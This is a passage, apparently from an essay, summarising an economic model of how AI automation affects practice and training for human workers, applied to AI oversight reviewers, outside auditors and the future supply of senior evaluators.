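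Whether workers can change jobs can also affect who gets to practise. If they can't leave, a company in the model gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and their skill matters to the company only as a backup. If they can leave, the company may give more practice to workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, because extra skill helps them most in the job market. If the same holds for oversight, juniors might get less practice even though they need it most.

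The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that the AI always does better than the worker when it functions, which may not be true for reviewers who notice faults the checker misses. For these reviewers, some practice improves their work immediately. But the problem of portable skill probably does apply to oversight staff, since a reviewer trained by a developer could take the same skills to an outside auditor. The public might benefit from that move, but the developer would have paid for the training. Developers and auditors could reduce this problem by sharing the cost of training cases and courses, which would also be cheaper than each preparing its own.

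Employers also have little immediate reason to worry about the supply of experts. Gan's model assumes that today's senior evaluators come from juniors hired years earlier, so hiring fewer juniors doesn't affect the number of seniors until the smaller group reaches seniority. If 3.3% of seniors leave each year, an illustrative figure, half of the eventual decline then takes about two more decades. In AI, careers are probably shorter and people probably become senior sooner, so a shortage of evaluators could appear much faster, but companies would still be unable to train replacements quickly once it did.
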